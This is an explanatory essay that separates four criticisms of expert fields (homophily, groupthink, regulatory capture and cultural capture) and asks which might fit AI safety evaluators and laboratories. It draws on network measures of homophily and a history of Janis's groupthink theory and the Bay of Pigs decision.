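# Homophily, groupthink, regulatory capture and cultural capture: how to tell four criticisms of expert fields apart, and which could fit AI safety

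## What are the four charges, and why are they confused?

Homophily, groupthink, regulatory capture and cultural capture are four explanations for why experts in a field might agree too readily with one another, or with the industry they study. Homophily is a term from sociology, and the psychologist Irving Janis developed the theory of groupthink. Regulatory capture comes from economics and political science, and the legal scholar James Kwak introduced cultural capture in writing about bank regulation. Critics have brought all four charges against AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and they often treat several of them as one. But the four are claims about different things, and good evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

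In an invented case, Ruth works for an evaluator, an organisation that tests AI models or audits the companies that develop them. She learned the work on a training programme alongside staff from a large AI laboratory, and most of her friends are also friends with them. She would like a job at the laboratory in a few years. She agrees with its researchers about which dangers from AI are pressing and which are far-fetched. This spring her team tested the laboratory's newest model and reported no reason to delay its release.

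Perhaps the friendships are all there is to explain. Few people care about Ruth's subject, and those who do tend to find one another. Homophily is the tendency of people to form ties with others who resemble them. It is a property of the ties in a population, so Ruth cannot display it by herself. To detect it, somebody has to count ties across the field and compare the count with what chance would produce. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) does this for computer scientists who write papers together, comparing how often same-race and same-gender collaborations occur with how often they would occur under random mixing. Even a large excess of such collaborations would not show whether Ruth's team had judged the model correctly.

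If two of Ruth's colleagues were worried by one test result but said nothing at the meeting where the team agreed its report, because everyone else seemed content, that would be self-censorship, a typical symptom of groupthink. Groupthink, in Janis's sense, occurs when a cohesive decision-making group's drive for agreement overrides its appraisal of the alternatives. It concerns one group's decision and doesn't require the laboratory's involvement. A team of evaluators who all loathed the company could fall into groupthink just as easily, and would then publish a report that was too harsh.

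Regulatory capture does need the laboratory to act. It occurs when an industry deliberately and repeatedly shifts an agency's regulatory policy from the public interest towards the industry's own. Here, the charge would be that the laboratory holds out the prospect of jobs to agreeable testers, or lets it be known that awkward ones will lose access to its models, and that the reports soften over time. Ruth's hope of a job gives the laboratory a possible way to influence her, but it doesn't prove that anyone has used it, and one mild report doesn't establish a pattern. If her employer is a nonprofit with no legal power over the release, it has no regulatory policy for the laboratory to shift, so the charge in its strict form has to be about a government body that relies on the nonprofit's work.

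Or perhaps nobody offered Ruth anything, and she believes what she says. She learned which risks to consider serious from people she admires and wants to resemble, and she would now believe something else if she had spent those years among the laboratory's critics. Cultural capture, which some writers call cognitive capture, is industry influence that works through shared identity, status and relationships, so that the influenced person sincerely holds the industry's view. The charge is about an overseer's beliefs and how she came to hold them.

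Ruth and the laboratory's researchers may also agree because they checked the same results separately and the evidence supports their conclusion. This innocent explanation is well-founded consensus, meaning agreement produced by good evidence that members assessed with some independence. Toxicologists train together, marry each other and take jobs in industry, but they agree that arsenic is poisonous because the evidence shows it is. No one should accept any of the four charges unless it explains the agreement better than well-founded consensus does.

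### Why a dense network fits every reading

The first description of Ruth isn't enough to tell which reading is right. Each reading needed an extra fact: a count of ties, an unspoken doubt, an inducement, a history of how she came to her beliefs, or a separate check of the evidence. Critics usually know about the ties but not the extra fact.

A network is dense when a large share of the possible ties among its members exist. A map of such a network shows who knows, employs, pays or writes with whom, but not why each tie formed or what passed along it. Two friends may agree because their shared views brought them together, because one persuaded the other, or because both read the same paper, and the map shows the same line between them in each case.

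A field's size also affects how densely connected it is. Suppose every specialist works with 40 others, chosen at random. Two people in a field of 200 have about a one in five chance of working together, compared with about one in 500 in a field of 20,000. The small field is a hundred times denser, even though its members are no more selective about whom they work with.

Close ties don't guarantee agreement either. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 people in the field. The interviewer met more opposition to the field's standard views than expected, and the field seemed more split on important questions than an outsider might infer. The sample is small and the interviews are more than two years old, but they are a reason not to infer people's opinions from their friendships.

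### The AI safety network

Ruth's world has a real counterpart. The laboratories at its centre, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models and employ their own safety staff. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research study safety outside the companies. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test the companies' models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. University groups do related research, and training programmes such as MATS pair newcomers with established mentors. Much of the money comes from philanthropic funders, above all Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Governments have their own institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's mission as giving governments an empirical understanding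 of how safe these systems are.

People move among all of these. Celia Ford traced some of the moves in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* (Transformer, December 2025). METR's founder and several of its researchers came from the laboratories, and it hired others from Coefficient Giving. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and was by then head of safety at the US Center. Miles Brundage went from advising OpenAI to running AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent auditing of AI companies, and discussed the move on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). Funding links them too. Ford put Coefficient Giving's grants for work on advanced AI at more than $205m since January 2024, and many of the field's donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving to where it does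 most good. (Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, so the publication belongs to the network it was criticising.) *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps another set of links, between researchers who have written papers together. Ford also thought it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a leading laboratory.

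### One essay, several charges

The published criticism closest to Ruth's case is *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, which appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong in March 2026. Its writer advises ControlAI, a campaigning organisation, and recommends it as a better use of donors' money than evaluation, so is not neutral. The third part of the essay concludes that evaluators are not independent of the AI companies, but it makes several different claims to support that one conclusion.

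| Claim in the essay | Charge it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Senior people at METR and the UK institute used to work at the laboratories | Homophily, at most: a claim about ties | Whether the overlap is larger than a small field would produce anyway |
| Evaluators who share the companies' culture will share their biases and test for the same things | Cultural capture, if the outlook came from the companies; homophily, if the evaluators already had it | Where the outlook came from |
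| Auditors will need their assessments to look reasonable to friends at the companies | Self-censorship, as in groupthink, though these friends sit outside the group that decides | Whether any auditor has dropped a finding for this reason |
| Criticism could hurt the careers of people who may want to join the companies | Regulatory capture through the revolving door, the movement of staff between an industry and its overseers | Whether a company has rewarded or punished anyone |
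| Companies control access to their models, and insiders say that public criticism would cost them that access | Regulatory capture by threat | Whether a company made the threat or the evaluators merely expect it |

Some of these claims conflict when applied to the same person. An auditor who sincerely shares the company's view has no criticism to withhold, while one who withholds criticism for fear of losing access has not adopted the company's view on that point. Both kinds of auditor could work in the same office, and "not independent" describes both, even though their problems are different.

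The claim about access is the most serious of the five, because it describes leverage that a company could use immediately. The evidence for it comes mainly from unnamed insiders. An interview with METR's chief executive gives it some support, since she said that METR had worked under non-disclosure agreements and that she would not call its work so far meaningful oversight. One commenter who was otherwise hostile to the essay said the worry about access was a much better criticism than the links between people, which the commenter called guilt by association.

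That dispute was over the essay's mention that the US institute's head of safety had once been a housemate of Anthropic's chief executive. Another commenter objected that this was nine years ago and that anyone alleging favouritism should produce evidence of it. The essay's writer answered that association is still evidence in the probabilistic sense, since people who choose to live and work together are more likely to share views. The writer is right, but this supports a claim of similar opinions, not one of favouritism or a softened test.

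An evaluator's ties to a company can be weak evidence that the company controls it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine in ten evaluators under a company's control employ its former staff, and that eight in ten evaluators free of its control do too, because hardly anyone else knows the work. Someone who thought control was as likely as not, and then learned that an evaluator employed former staff, should raise their estimate only from 50% to about 53%.

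A second essay uses one label, regulatory capture, for several of the charges. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, discusses the prospect that wealthy Anthropic employees will fund the organisations that oversee Anthropic, and describes this as "akin to (or straight up is) regulatory capture". Under that heading it includes donors who favour congenial organisations, employees whose idea of safety narrows through immersion in the company, and shared networks that reinforce both. The narrowing is cultural capture, and the networks are homophily. The donors' behaviour is hard to call regulatory capture, because that charge requires an industry's intent and the writer insists that no one designed the arrangement. The writer also asks whether this is just a community funding what it believes in, and answers that capture begins once the money weakens an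 organisation's capacity to publish findings that threaten the funder, even if the occasion never arises. That describes a vulnerability to capture, which may well be worth fixing but can exist for years without anyone capturing the organisation.

The confusion in forum posts was already present in academic writing, which has long counted personal networks among the routes to regulatory capture. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), for example, lists overlapping professional circles alongside lobbying, campaign finance and corruption. Within a few lines on regulatory capture, *Both eyes open* (2023) covers collusion, regulators who come from the industry's own network, and "group-think" about what the risks are. Some definitions are broad enough to allow this. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines regulatory capture as the process by which special interests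 affect state intervention in any form. Taken literally, that definition covers a company that changes a regulator's mind with a true and relevant argument.

The charges are also confused partly because one problem can cause another. Homophily can fill a team with people who start from the same assumptions, which may make groupthink more likely. A revolving door between an industry and its regulator can spread the industry's outlook as well as give officials an incentive to favor it. But a critic who has shown the first problem still needs evidence that it led to the second.

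### Different remedies

If the trouble in Ruth's field is homophily, the remedy is to recruit people from other disciplines and cities and to fund work by groups with no friends at the laboratories. Groupthink calls for changes in how a team decides. Members might write down their judgements before discussing them, and one person might be assigned to attack the draft. Regulatory capture calls for legal and financial measures, such as a waiting period before Ruth may join a company she has tested, money that the industry does not control, and a right of access to models that no company can withdraw. Cultural capture is harder to treat, because Ruth has broken no rule and is hiding nothing. She would need regular, serious contact with informed people who see the risks differently, and her employer would need to give those people standing.

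The wrong remedy can fail to fix the fault. A two-year ban on joining the laboratory would remove Ruth's incentive to please it but would not change her sincere beliefs. An anonymous channel for dissent does not help a team in which nobody has doubts. New recruits from other fields will not help much if the laboratory can still cut off access when it dislikes a report.

If the agreement is well-founded, each of these measures has drawbacks and little benefit. The waiting period is the clearest example. The commenter who complained of guilt by association also pointed out that financial regulators hire from Wall Street because they need people who understand finance, and that such people are rare. A rule that kept former laboratory staff out of evaluation would exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model, whether or not any laboratory had ever pressured them.

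## What is homophily, and how much of it should a specialist field have?

In the 1920s, sociologists recorded that schoolchildren made friends mostly with children like themselves. Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton named this pattern homophily in a 1954 study of friendship in Hilltown and Craftown. They distinguished status homophily, which is similarity in social position (age, race, religion, occupation), from value homophily, which is similarity in attitudes and beliefs. McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook reviewed later research in *Birds of a Feather* (2001) and found homophily in almost every type of tie studied, from marriage to appearing together in public.

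Critics of an expert field mostly worry about value homophily, since their complaint is that the experts think alike. But they usually observe status instead, such as where the experts trained and who once worked for whom. Inferring values from status is reasonable up to a point. McPherson and colleagues thought that shared values often come from shared social position. But the inference can fail for any particular group, so a critic still has to check what its members believe.

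### Counting ties against chance

If nine in ten people in a field are men, a man who picked his colleagues at random would end up with about nine men in every ten. This unavoidable likeness is baseline homophily, the share of same-group ties that chance alone would produce, given the sizes of the groups. Same-group ties beyond that level are called inbreeding homophily. McPherson and colleagues warn against reading the term as an accusation of cliquishness, because the excess may come from people's preferences, from the clubs and workplaces where they meet, or from another trait that correlates with the one under study.

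Researchers often measure the excess with an index that the sociologist James Coleman proposed in 1958:

inbreeding homophily = (H − w) / (1 − w)

Here H is the share of a group's ties that stay inside the group, and w is the group's share of the population. The numerator is the excess over chance, and the denominator is the largest possible excess. The index is 0 when members form ties without regard to group, 1 when all their ties are inside it, and negative when they have fewer ties to one another than expected by chance.

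Suppose 60% of a group's ties are with its own members. If the group is 10% of the population, the index is (0.60 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 0.56. If the group is 55% of the population, the index is only 0.11, because chance alone would account for most of those ties. The correction matters because big groups tend to have more same-group ties than small ones. *An Economic Model of Friendship* (Currarini, Jackson and Pin, 2007) found that every group still favoured its own after allowing for size, and that middle-sized groups did so most. In an extreme case from the research that McPherson and colleagues reviewed, American Jews were less than 2% of the population but married one another about 80% of the time, which gives an index of about 0.8.

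The hard part is choosing the population for comparison. Suppose 36 of the 40 people Ruth works with are AI safety researchers, and her colleagues' ties look the same. If safety researchers are 2% of all AI researchers (another invented figure), the group's index is 0.90. But most AI researchers work on subjects like translation or advertising, and Ruth would have had no reason to work with them. Among people who test models for dangerous abilities, perhaps 85% would count as safety researchers, which would make the index 0.33 for the same ties. The 0.90 mostly reflects the fact that specialists work with other specialists. A useful count would compare Ruth only with people who know her subject, and would look for sorting by something other than the subject, such as a former employer or a social movement.

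To describe a whole network instead of one group, researchers use assortativity, which Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, defines as:

r = (Σ eᵢᵢ − Σ aᵢbᵢ) / (1 − Σ aᵢbᵢ)

Σ eᵢᵢ is the share of all ties that join two people of the same type. aᵢ and bᵢ are the shares of tie-ends on each side that belong to type i, so Σ aᵢbᵢ is the share of same-type ties that random mixing would produce. Like Coleman's index, the score divides the observed excess of same-type ties by the largest possible excess. A score of 0 means that same-type ties are as common as they would be under random mixing, 1 means that every tie is within a type, and a negative score means that people connect with their own type less often than they would by chance.

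Newman applies the formula to a 1992 survey of heterosexual partners in San Francisco. About 74% of partnerships were between people of the same racial or ethnic group, compared with 31% expected under random mixing, so r is about 0.62. He gets nearly as high a score, 0.59, for American college football, where the ties are games and the types are conferences, the mostly regional leagues that colleges belong to. Scheduling alone can produce this score, whether or not teams like their conference rivals. Ties in a research field can also form for practical reasons, such as a shared building or a joint grant.

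A single score for a whole network can also hide differences within it. *Multiscale mixing patterns in networks* (2017) presents five small networks that all have an assortativity of exactly 0 but very different mixing patterns. A field that mixes well on average could still contain a group that is almost closed to outsiders.

### Choice, influence and surroundings

A count can show that connected people are more alike than they would be by chance, but not whether this is because they chose people like themselves, influenced each other or shared the same surroundings.

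Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, explain the problem with a question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian might jump because his friend Joey's example inspired him. Or the two may have become friends through a shared love of roller coasters, and the same thrill-seeking leads them both to jump. Or they may both be standing on a bridge that is about to collapse. An onlooker would see two friends jump in every case, but holding Joey back would help stop Ian only if Joey's example is the cause.

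Shalizi and Thomas prove that knowing which friend acted first is not enough to tell whether he influenced the other. Suppose that an unrecorded trait, such as a taste for risk, affects both whom people befriend and what they do. What Joey did last year is evidence of his taste for risk. Because he and Ian are friends, it is also evidence of Ian's, which helps to predict what Ian will do next. So Joey's past behaviour predicts Ian's future behaviour even if Joey has no influence on him. Allowing for Ian's own past behaviour does not remove the problem, and neither does adding a third friend to the analysis.

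Researchers can separate influence from homophily by recording the traits that drive the behaviour or those that drive the friendships, or by making strong assumptions about how everything fits together, but each of these options is demanding. In one of the better attempts, Sinan Aral and colleagues studied how an online service spread among users of a messaging network, and compared users who were similar on 46 recorded characteristics. Shalizi and Thomas point out that the effect of any unrecorded trait could still be mistaken for influence. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that existing network data are very unlikely to include enough about people to rule such traits out, and that the effects of shared surroundings can also be mistaken for influence.

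The opposite error is also possible. When people befriend others like themselves and then influence one another, a trait can predict an opinion without having any effect on it. Suppose former laboratory staff at several evaluators mostly talk to each other, and one of them makes an argument for a particular test that convinces the others. A survey would then find that people with a laboratory background are more likely to support the test, even though working at a laboratory didn't teach any of them to support it.

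Studies that follow people over time separate choice from influence better than a single snapshot does, and they have tended to favour choice. Until the 1970s, most researchers credited peer pressure when teenage friends were alike in smoking marijuana or doing well at school. According to McPherson and colleagues, studies that followed American teenagers in that decade suggested that they mainly picked friends who already behaved as they did. McPherson and colleagues judged that the same held for attitudes. More recently, Jackson, Nei and colleagues (2022), in *The Dynamics of Networks and Homophily*, followed university students' friendships and study partnerships over several years. Connected students were somewhat alike in their altruism, study habits and attitude to risk, but Jackson and colleagues found little evidence that they grew more alike. Hidden traits usually make influence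 look larger than it is, so Shalizi and Thomas's objection weakens a finding of little influence less than a finding of a lot. Still, these were students, and it is probably harder to talk someone out of a taste for risk than out of a view about which AI evaluations matter.

Some of this may not be entirely a matter of choice. In *Identifying Sources of Racial Homophily in High School Friendship Networks*, Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2009) used a model to separate students' preferences from their chances of meeting. They found that students preferred friends of their own race and also met people of their own race more often than the school's make-up would suggest.

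People also overestimate how much their friends agree with them. McPherson and colleagues note that people tend to assume agreement and tend not to discuss the subjects on which they differ. A researcher who asked Ruth what her friends believed could therefore overestimate how alike they all were, so it would be safer to ask each friend separately.

### What homophily does to beliefs

The worry about a close-knit field is that its members' ties affect their beliefs. Golub and Jackson (2012) studied this with a simple model in *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics*. Each person starts with a numerical opinion on a question of fact, and in each round replaces it with the average of their contacts' opinions.

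Take two groups of equal size, and let f be the share of each person's ties that stay inside their own group. If the groups' average opinions are A and B, then after one round they are:

A′ = fA + (1 − f)B

B′ = fB + (1 − f)A

Subtracting B′ from A′ gives A′ − B′ = (2f − 1)(A − B), so the gap between the groups shrinks to 2f − 1 times its previous size every round.

Suppose that evaluators put the chance of an accident at 10% and a group of outside engineers put it at 50%. If f is 0.8, the factor is 0.6. After one round the evaluators are at 18% and the engineers at 42%, and after five rounds less than a tenth of the original gap remains. If f is 0.95, the factor is 0.9, and the gap takes 22 rounds to fall below a tenth of its original size. Both groups approach 30% in either case. They fail to converge only if f is exactly 1, which means that nobody has a contact outside their own group.

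When each group is half of the population, the factor 2f − 1 also equals both Coleman's index and the network's assortativity. In this simple case, the homophily score is therefore the proportion of the disagreement that remains after each round of discussion.

Golub and Jackson show that, above a low threshold, the density of ties makes essentially no difference to how long a group takes to agree. If everyone had twice as many contacts in the same proportions, the average opinion they heard would be about the same. A rumour, by contrast, needs only one contact to pass it on, so density speeds it up and homophily has little effect. News of a colleague's resignation might cross AI safety in an afternoon, while a disagreement between two camps in the field lasts for years. Density, which critics of a small field notice first, therefore doesn't explain why its camps stay apart.

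Homophily slows down agreement between groups, but by itself it doesn't make either group wrong, because the equations don't include the truth. If the real chance of the accident is 10%, the evaluators were right to begin with, and talking to the engineers makes their estimate worse. But if it is 50%, the evaluators need correcting, and talking mostly to each other delays that.

But homophily can prolong an error that has some other cause. Golub and Jackson consider a society that must vote on a question of fact when a minority holds most of the better evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 38 of the 40 people in the minority start with evidence for the right answer, but only 25 of the 60 in the majority do. An immediate vote would favor the right answer, 63 to 37. If the members of each group first talk among themselves, the 25 give way to the other 35, and the society votes 60 to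 40 for the wrong answer. The majority changes its mind only after enough information has passed between the groups, which takes longer the more homophily there is. In the meantime, an outsider would find a large majority united behind the wrong answer, although nobody had silenced or paid anyone.

The model assumes that no new evidence arrives, that people give no extra weight to a contact who knows more, and that they never drop a friend over a disagreement. Golub and Jackson defend it partly by arguing that models of perfectly rational learners predict agreement much faster than it happens. For example, in an October 2004 US poll, 47% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats believed that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction just before the invasion. Sixteen months later the figures were 41% and 7%. Experts who can run an experiment should reach agreement faster. The model probably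 fits a research field best on questions that no available experiment can settle, where people have to rely on one another's judgement.

### How sorted are other research fields?

A score for AI safety would mean little without others to compare it with. Pepe and Rodriguez (2009), in *Collaboration in sensor network research*, provide one of the more useful comparisons because they studied a small specialist community and looked up each member's details by hand. Their network has 291 people who wrote papers connected with a Californian research centre between 2001 and 2007. The US National Science Foundation had funded the centre to bring together several universities and disciplines. The network's scores appear below with Newman's two.

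| Network | Ties sorted by | Assortativity |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual partners in San Francisco, 1992 (Newman) | Race or ethnicity | 0.62 |
| US college football games, 2000 (Newman) | Conference | 0.59 |
| Sensor-research co-authors, 2001–07 (Pepe and Rodriguez) | University or other institution | 0.54 |
| The same co-authors | Academic department | 0.47 |
| The same co-authors | Country of origin | 0.37 |
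| The same co-authors | Academic rank | 0.18 |

Scientists whose funder wanted them to work across institutions still sorted themselves by institution almost as strongly as football teams do by conference. By comparison, a score of 0.5 for AI safety researchers sorted by employer would be unremarkable.

Zhou and Karaman (2025), in *Networks of the Future*, give far larger figures. They estimate that the odds of two authors writing together are 967 times higher if they share an institution and 70 times higher if they share a subject area. They present this as a warning for psychology, but they studied only researchers who publish on human-AI teaming, which is about how people and AI systems work together. The full data set has 2,860 authors and 966 publications, but both estimates come from the 779 authors who published in 2025.

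The figure of 967 is less surprising given that it multiplies very small odds. Their model gives an arbitrary pair of authors less than a 0.1% chance of collaborating. In addition, one paper by four people at the same university creates six same-institution ties.

The figures are also unstable, which is a worse problem. For 2022, the same method gives the opposite result for institutions, with the odds of writing together 72% lower for colleagues than for researchers at different institutions. Zhou and Karaman conclude that the field has retreated into institutional silos, but it is hard to believe that researchers reversed their habits so completely in three years. The 2022 estimates for institution and subject are also exactly equal and opposite, with identical margins of error, which may mean that the model could not separate the two effects or that the table contains an error. The manuscript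 was still under review in December 2025, and the 967 figure is not a suitable benchmark for other fields.

Their simpler counts are more reliable. Only 19% of the human-AI teaming authors belong to the largest connected cluster, which is the largest group of people linked by chains of co-authors. Earlier studies found shares of 57% in computer science, 89% in high-energy physics and 93% in biomedical research. Human-AI teaming is a young subject, and many of its research teams have apparently never worked with each other. Critics of AI safety instead complain that everyone in that field is connected.

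### What clustering gains and what it costs

Specialists have good reasons to associate with each other. People with the same training can communicate without explaining every term, and they can spot mistakes that an outsider would miss. McPherson and colleagues report that ties between unlike people break more often, which matters for research that takes years. They also describe Judith Blau's study of high-energy physicists, who were already a small elite. Even among them, local contacts depended heavily on specialty, achievements and whether the physicist mainly taught, but people don't generally treat this as a reason to doubt the physics.

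Homophily harms a field when outsiders know something its members don't. Information that travels through social ties tends to stay among similar people, so a result from another discipline may arrive slowly and depend on very few people to carry it. In human-AI teaming research, about a third of the shortest paths between people in the largest cluster ran through a single author, and Zhou and Karaman warn that the cluster could break up if people like that left.

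*Social Learning with Endogenous Information and the Countervailing Effects of Homophily* (2026) models when homophily helps and when it does harm. People in two groups choose between a safe action and a risky one, and learn about the risky one by observing how it turned out for others. Keeping to their own group makes people readier to try the risky action if their group's experience is the more informative and each of them can observe enough of it. If they observe too few people, they get little information and herd towards the safe action without finding out whether the risky one was better, and more homophily makes this worse. By analogy, a research cluster benefits from learning mainly from its own members when it produces most of the relevant evidence and they see plenty of it. AI safety researchers may meet those conditions on how to test a model for deception, but they are much less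 likely to meet them on how regulation works or how companies behave under pressure, because other people have studied those subjects for decades.

No single homophily score is right for every specialist field. Heavy sorting by subject is normal and mostly useful. Sorting by former employer, city or social circle brings fewer benefits, because a competent colleague from elsewhere could check the work just as well. How much of this sorting is acceptable depends on the field's deadlines. If evaluators and their critics exchange views five times before a government settles a rule, then in Golub and Jackson's model 8% of the original disagreement remains when f is 0.8, and 59% remains when f is 0.95. The slower field might still reach agreement, but only after the rule was in force.

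### Does wider recruitment or joint work help?

The same arithmetic suggests that a closed field has the most to gain from a few outside ties. Lowering f from 0.95 to 0.90 cuts the time needed to remove nine-tenths of a disagreement from 22 rounds to 11, while lowering it from 0.85 to 0.80 cuts the time only from seven rounds to five. For Ruth, either change would mean replacing only two of her 40 working relationships.

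Recruiting different people doesn't guarantee that such ties will form. McPherson and colleagues report that among American children attending the same schools, third-graders had about two-thirds of the cross-race friendships that chance would produce, and by middle school the figure had fallen to a tenth. Jackson and colleagues found that students' homophily by gender and ethnicity hardly varied between university residences, which suggests that changing where people live may not help much either. The number of newcomers may matter. In classrooms with few children of one race, those children's cross-race friendships were more likely to become close, probably because they had fewer alternatives. Similarly, a critic of the laboratories who joins an evaluator alone will have to mix with the others, while ten who join together would be harder to ignore but could socialise mostly with each other.

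The evidence for joint work is somewhat better. In one study of job-hunting that McPherson and colleagues describe, women got less help from male contacts than from female ones, but the difference disappeared when the women and men belonged to the same voluntary organisation. A shared task or institution may therefore make ties between people who differ more useful as well as more numerous.

At the sensor research centre, assortativity by department fell from 0.57 in 2003 to 0.47 in 2007. Pepe and Rodriguez attribute the fall to the work itself, because computer scientists needed engineers, biologists and statisticians to put sensors in rivers and cities. The evidence is encouraging but weak, since there was no comparison group and the fall only reversed an earlier rise from the starting score of 0.46. Over the seven years studied, assortativity by institution rose from 0.44 to 0.54. Pepe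 and Rodriguez suspect that the headquarters the centre opened at one of its universities in 2005 caused this, but most of the increase came before then.

Zhou and Karaman propose that funders promote or even require teams from several institutions and disciplines, and they say somebody should test whether this works. A funder with enough grants could test it by offering a random half of its applicants money for a partner from outside the field. Random assignment would also avoid Shalizi and Thomas's problem, because the partners would not have chosen each other.

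## What did Janis mean by groupthink, and has the theory survived testing?

Janis wanted to know why capable people sometimes make terrible decisions together. He read hundreds of documents on American disasters, including the failure to prepare for Pearl Harbor, the escalation of the Vietnam War and the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. In *Groupthink*, he blamed the drive for agreement among the advisers behind the Bay of Pigs. He thought stupidity could not be the explanation, because they were among the most talented people ever to serve an American government. He modelled the word "groupthink" on the invented language in George Orwell's *1984* and meant it to be unflattering.

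Janis thought that as a group becomes closer, its members worry less that the others will punish them for speaking up, but become more reluctant to spoil the group's unity. So they go easy on one another's ideas, even in their private thoughts, and come to believe that the group's plan is sound. He did not mean that people keep quiet because they are afraid of the boss.

### From cohesion to fiasco

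Janis first published the idea in 1971 and developed it in books over the next 18 years. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) lays out the mature theory as a chain of causes, from the conditions a group works under to a decision that will probably fail.

The main precondition is cohesion, meaning that members value belonging to the group. Janis considered it necessary but not sufficient. Groupthink becomes likely when the organisation also has structural faults: the group is cut off from outsiders, its leader pushes a favourite option, it has no settled procedure for weighing alternatives, or its members share a background and an ideology. Homophily can produce the last of these faults, which is only one of several. The remaining preconditions are situational. Members face a serious threat and have little hope of finding a better answer than the leader's, and a recent failure, a very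 hard problem or a moral dilemma has shaken their confidence.

Janis argued that under these conditions, members start to seek agreement for its own sake. People who share responsibility for a grave decision are anxious about it, and they keep up each other's morale by agreeing. Janis used his cases to illustrate eight symptoms of this drive for agreement.

| Symptom | Example |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | When the navy lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers, the admiral at Pearl Harbor joked that they might be just off Honolulu |
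| Collective rationalisation | President Johnson's advisers expected six weeks of bombing to bring North Vietnam to talks; if it didn't, another four weeks would |
| Belief in the group's own morality | A senator told Kennedy's team of his misgivings about invading Cuba, and Kennedy moved to the next item without asking for reactions |
| Stereotypes of opponents | Kennedy's advisers assumed that Fidel Castro was not clever enough to put down an uprising |
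| Pressure on dissenters | Johnson greeted a doubtful aide, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing" |
| Self-censorship | Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff, opposed the Cuban plan in a memorandum but asked only "a few timid questions" in meetings |
| Illusion of unanimity | Kennedy and his secretaries of state and defence seemed to agree on the plan while making very different assumptions about it |
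| Self-appointed "mindguards" | The secretary of state, Dean Rusk, did not pass on the objections of three officials outside the group |

The symptoms lead to defects in how the group decides. It considers too few options and does not think through its objectives. It does not reconsider its preferred option when new risks appear, or revisit the options it has rejected. It seeks little expert information, favours evidence that supports its choice and makes no plan in case things go wrong.

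In a 1989 book that Aldag and Fuller quote, Janis said that an investigator who finds a few symptoms of groupthink must still check whether "practically all the symptoms were manifested" and whether the preconditions and defects were also present. The silence of Ruth's two worried colleagues would be only one of the eight symptoms.

The theory also covers less than the popular use of the word suggests. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, notes that Janis was mainly concerned with "hot" decisions, in which a severe threat and often a shortage of time make it hard to think calmly. Janis accepted that the symptoms might appear in business or any other field, but only where small, cohesive groups make the decisions. Several hundred researchers who share an opinion about AI are not such a group, although a team deciding over a tense weekend whether to publish a damaging report could be.

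### The Bay of Pigs

In April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs under a CIA plan. The invasion was over by the afternoon of 19 April. *Lessons Unlearned* (Warner, 1998) describes CIA officers in Washington listening as the exiles' commander radioed that he had nothing left to fight with. Kennedy had refused to send American forces to save the exiles because, according to the Kennedy School of Government's *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*, he feared that the Soviet Union would respond by moving against Berlin.

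Janis listed several false beliefs behind the decision. Kennedy's advisers thought that old B-26 bombers could destroy Castro's air force before the landing, that his army was too weak to dislodge the exiles, and that the United States could keep its own role secret. Janis accepted that faulty intelligence was largely to blame for the military errors, but he found it revealing that none of the advisers had questioned the CIA's planners about these beliefs.

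He also described how the meetings discouraged doubt. Kennedy asked more sceptical questions than anyone else, but he let the CIA's representatives rebut each objection at once and did not ask whether others shared it. When he went round the table for a final vote, he skipped Schlesinger, the one man there he knew had serious misgivings. The president's brother Robert had already heard Schlesinger's objections at a birthday party and told him that the president had made up his mind and needed everyone's help.

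Janis's best evidence was a comparison between the Bay of Pigs invasion and the Cuban missile crisis. Much the same people handled the missile crisis well eighteen months later, after Kennedy had changed how they worked, which makes it hard to blame the individuals for the earlier failure. But the change in procedure was not the only difference between the two decisions. By 1962 the group had also learned what could happen when they trusted a confident briefing.

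Later evidence has weakened Janis's account. The CIA's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, investigated the Bay of Pigs invasion internally, but his report stayed secret until the late 1990s. According to the National Security Archive (2026), Kirkpatrick concluded that the operation rested on chief planner Richard Bissell's assumption that the invasion would work "like a deus ex machina". If so, the central mistake began with Bissell rather than in the president's circle, although Janis could reply that the circle's job was to catch it.

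American Heritage describes the Bay of Pigs decision as the product of disorder more than cosy agreement. Kennedy made it after unstructured meetings with whoever happened to be around, nobody on his staff was directly responsible for the project, and Bissell collected the papers at the end of each meeting. This partly supports Janis, who lists a lack of procedure as a structural fault, but a shifting set of attendees doesn't sound like a close-knit group.

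The most direct challenge came from the organisational psychologist Roderick Kramer, in a collection of papers that Turner and Pratkanis introduced in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (1998). Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that Janis had been unable to use. He concluded that the advisers' wish to preserve their unity had mattered less than Janis thought. Kennedy and Johnson had judged their options mainly by the political consequences, and both wanted to avoid losses that would damage their reputations. On this view, the decisions may still have been bad, but because of how each president saw his choices.

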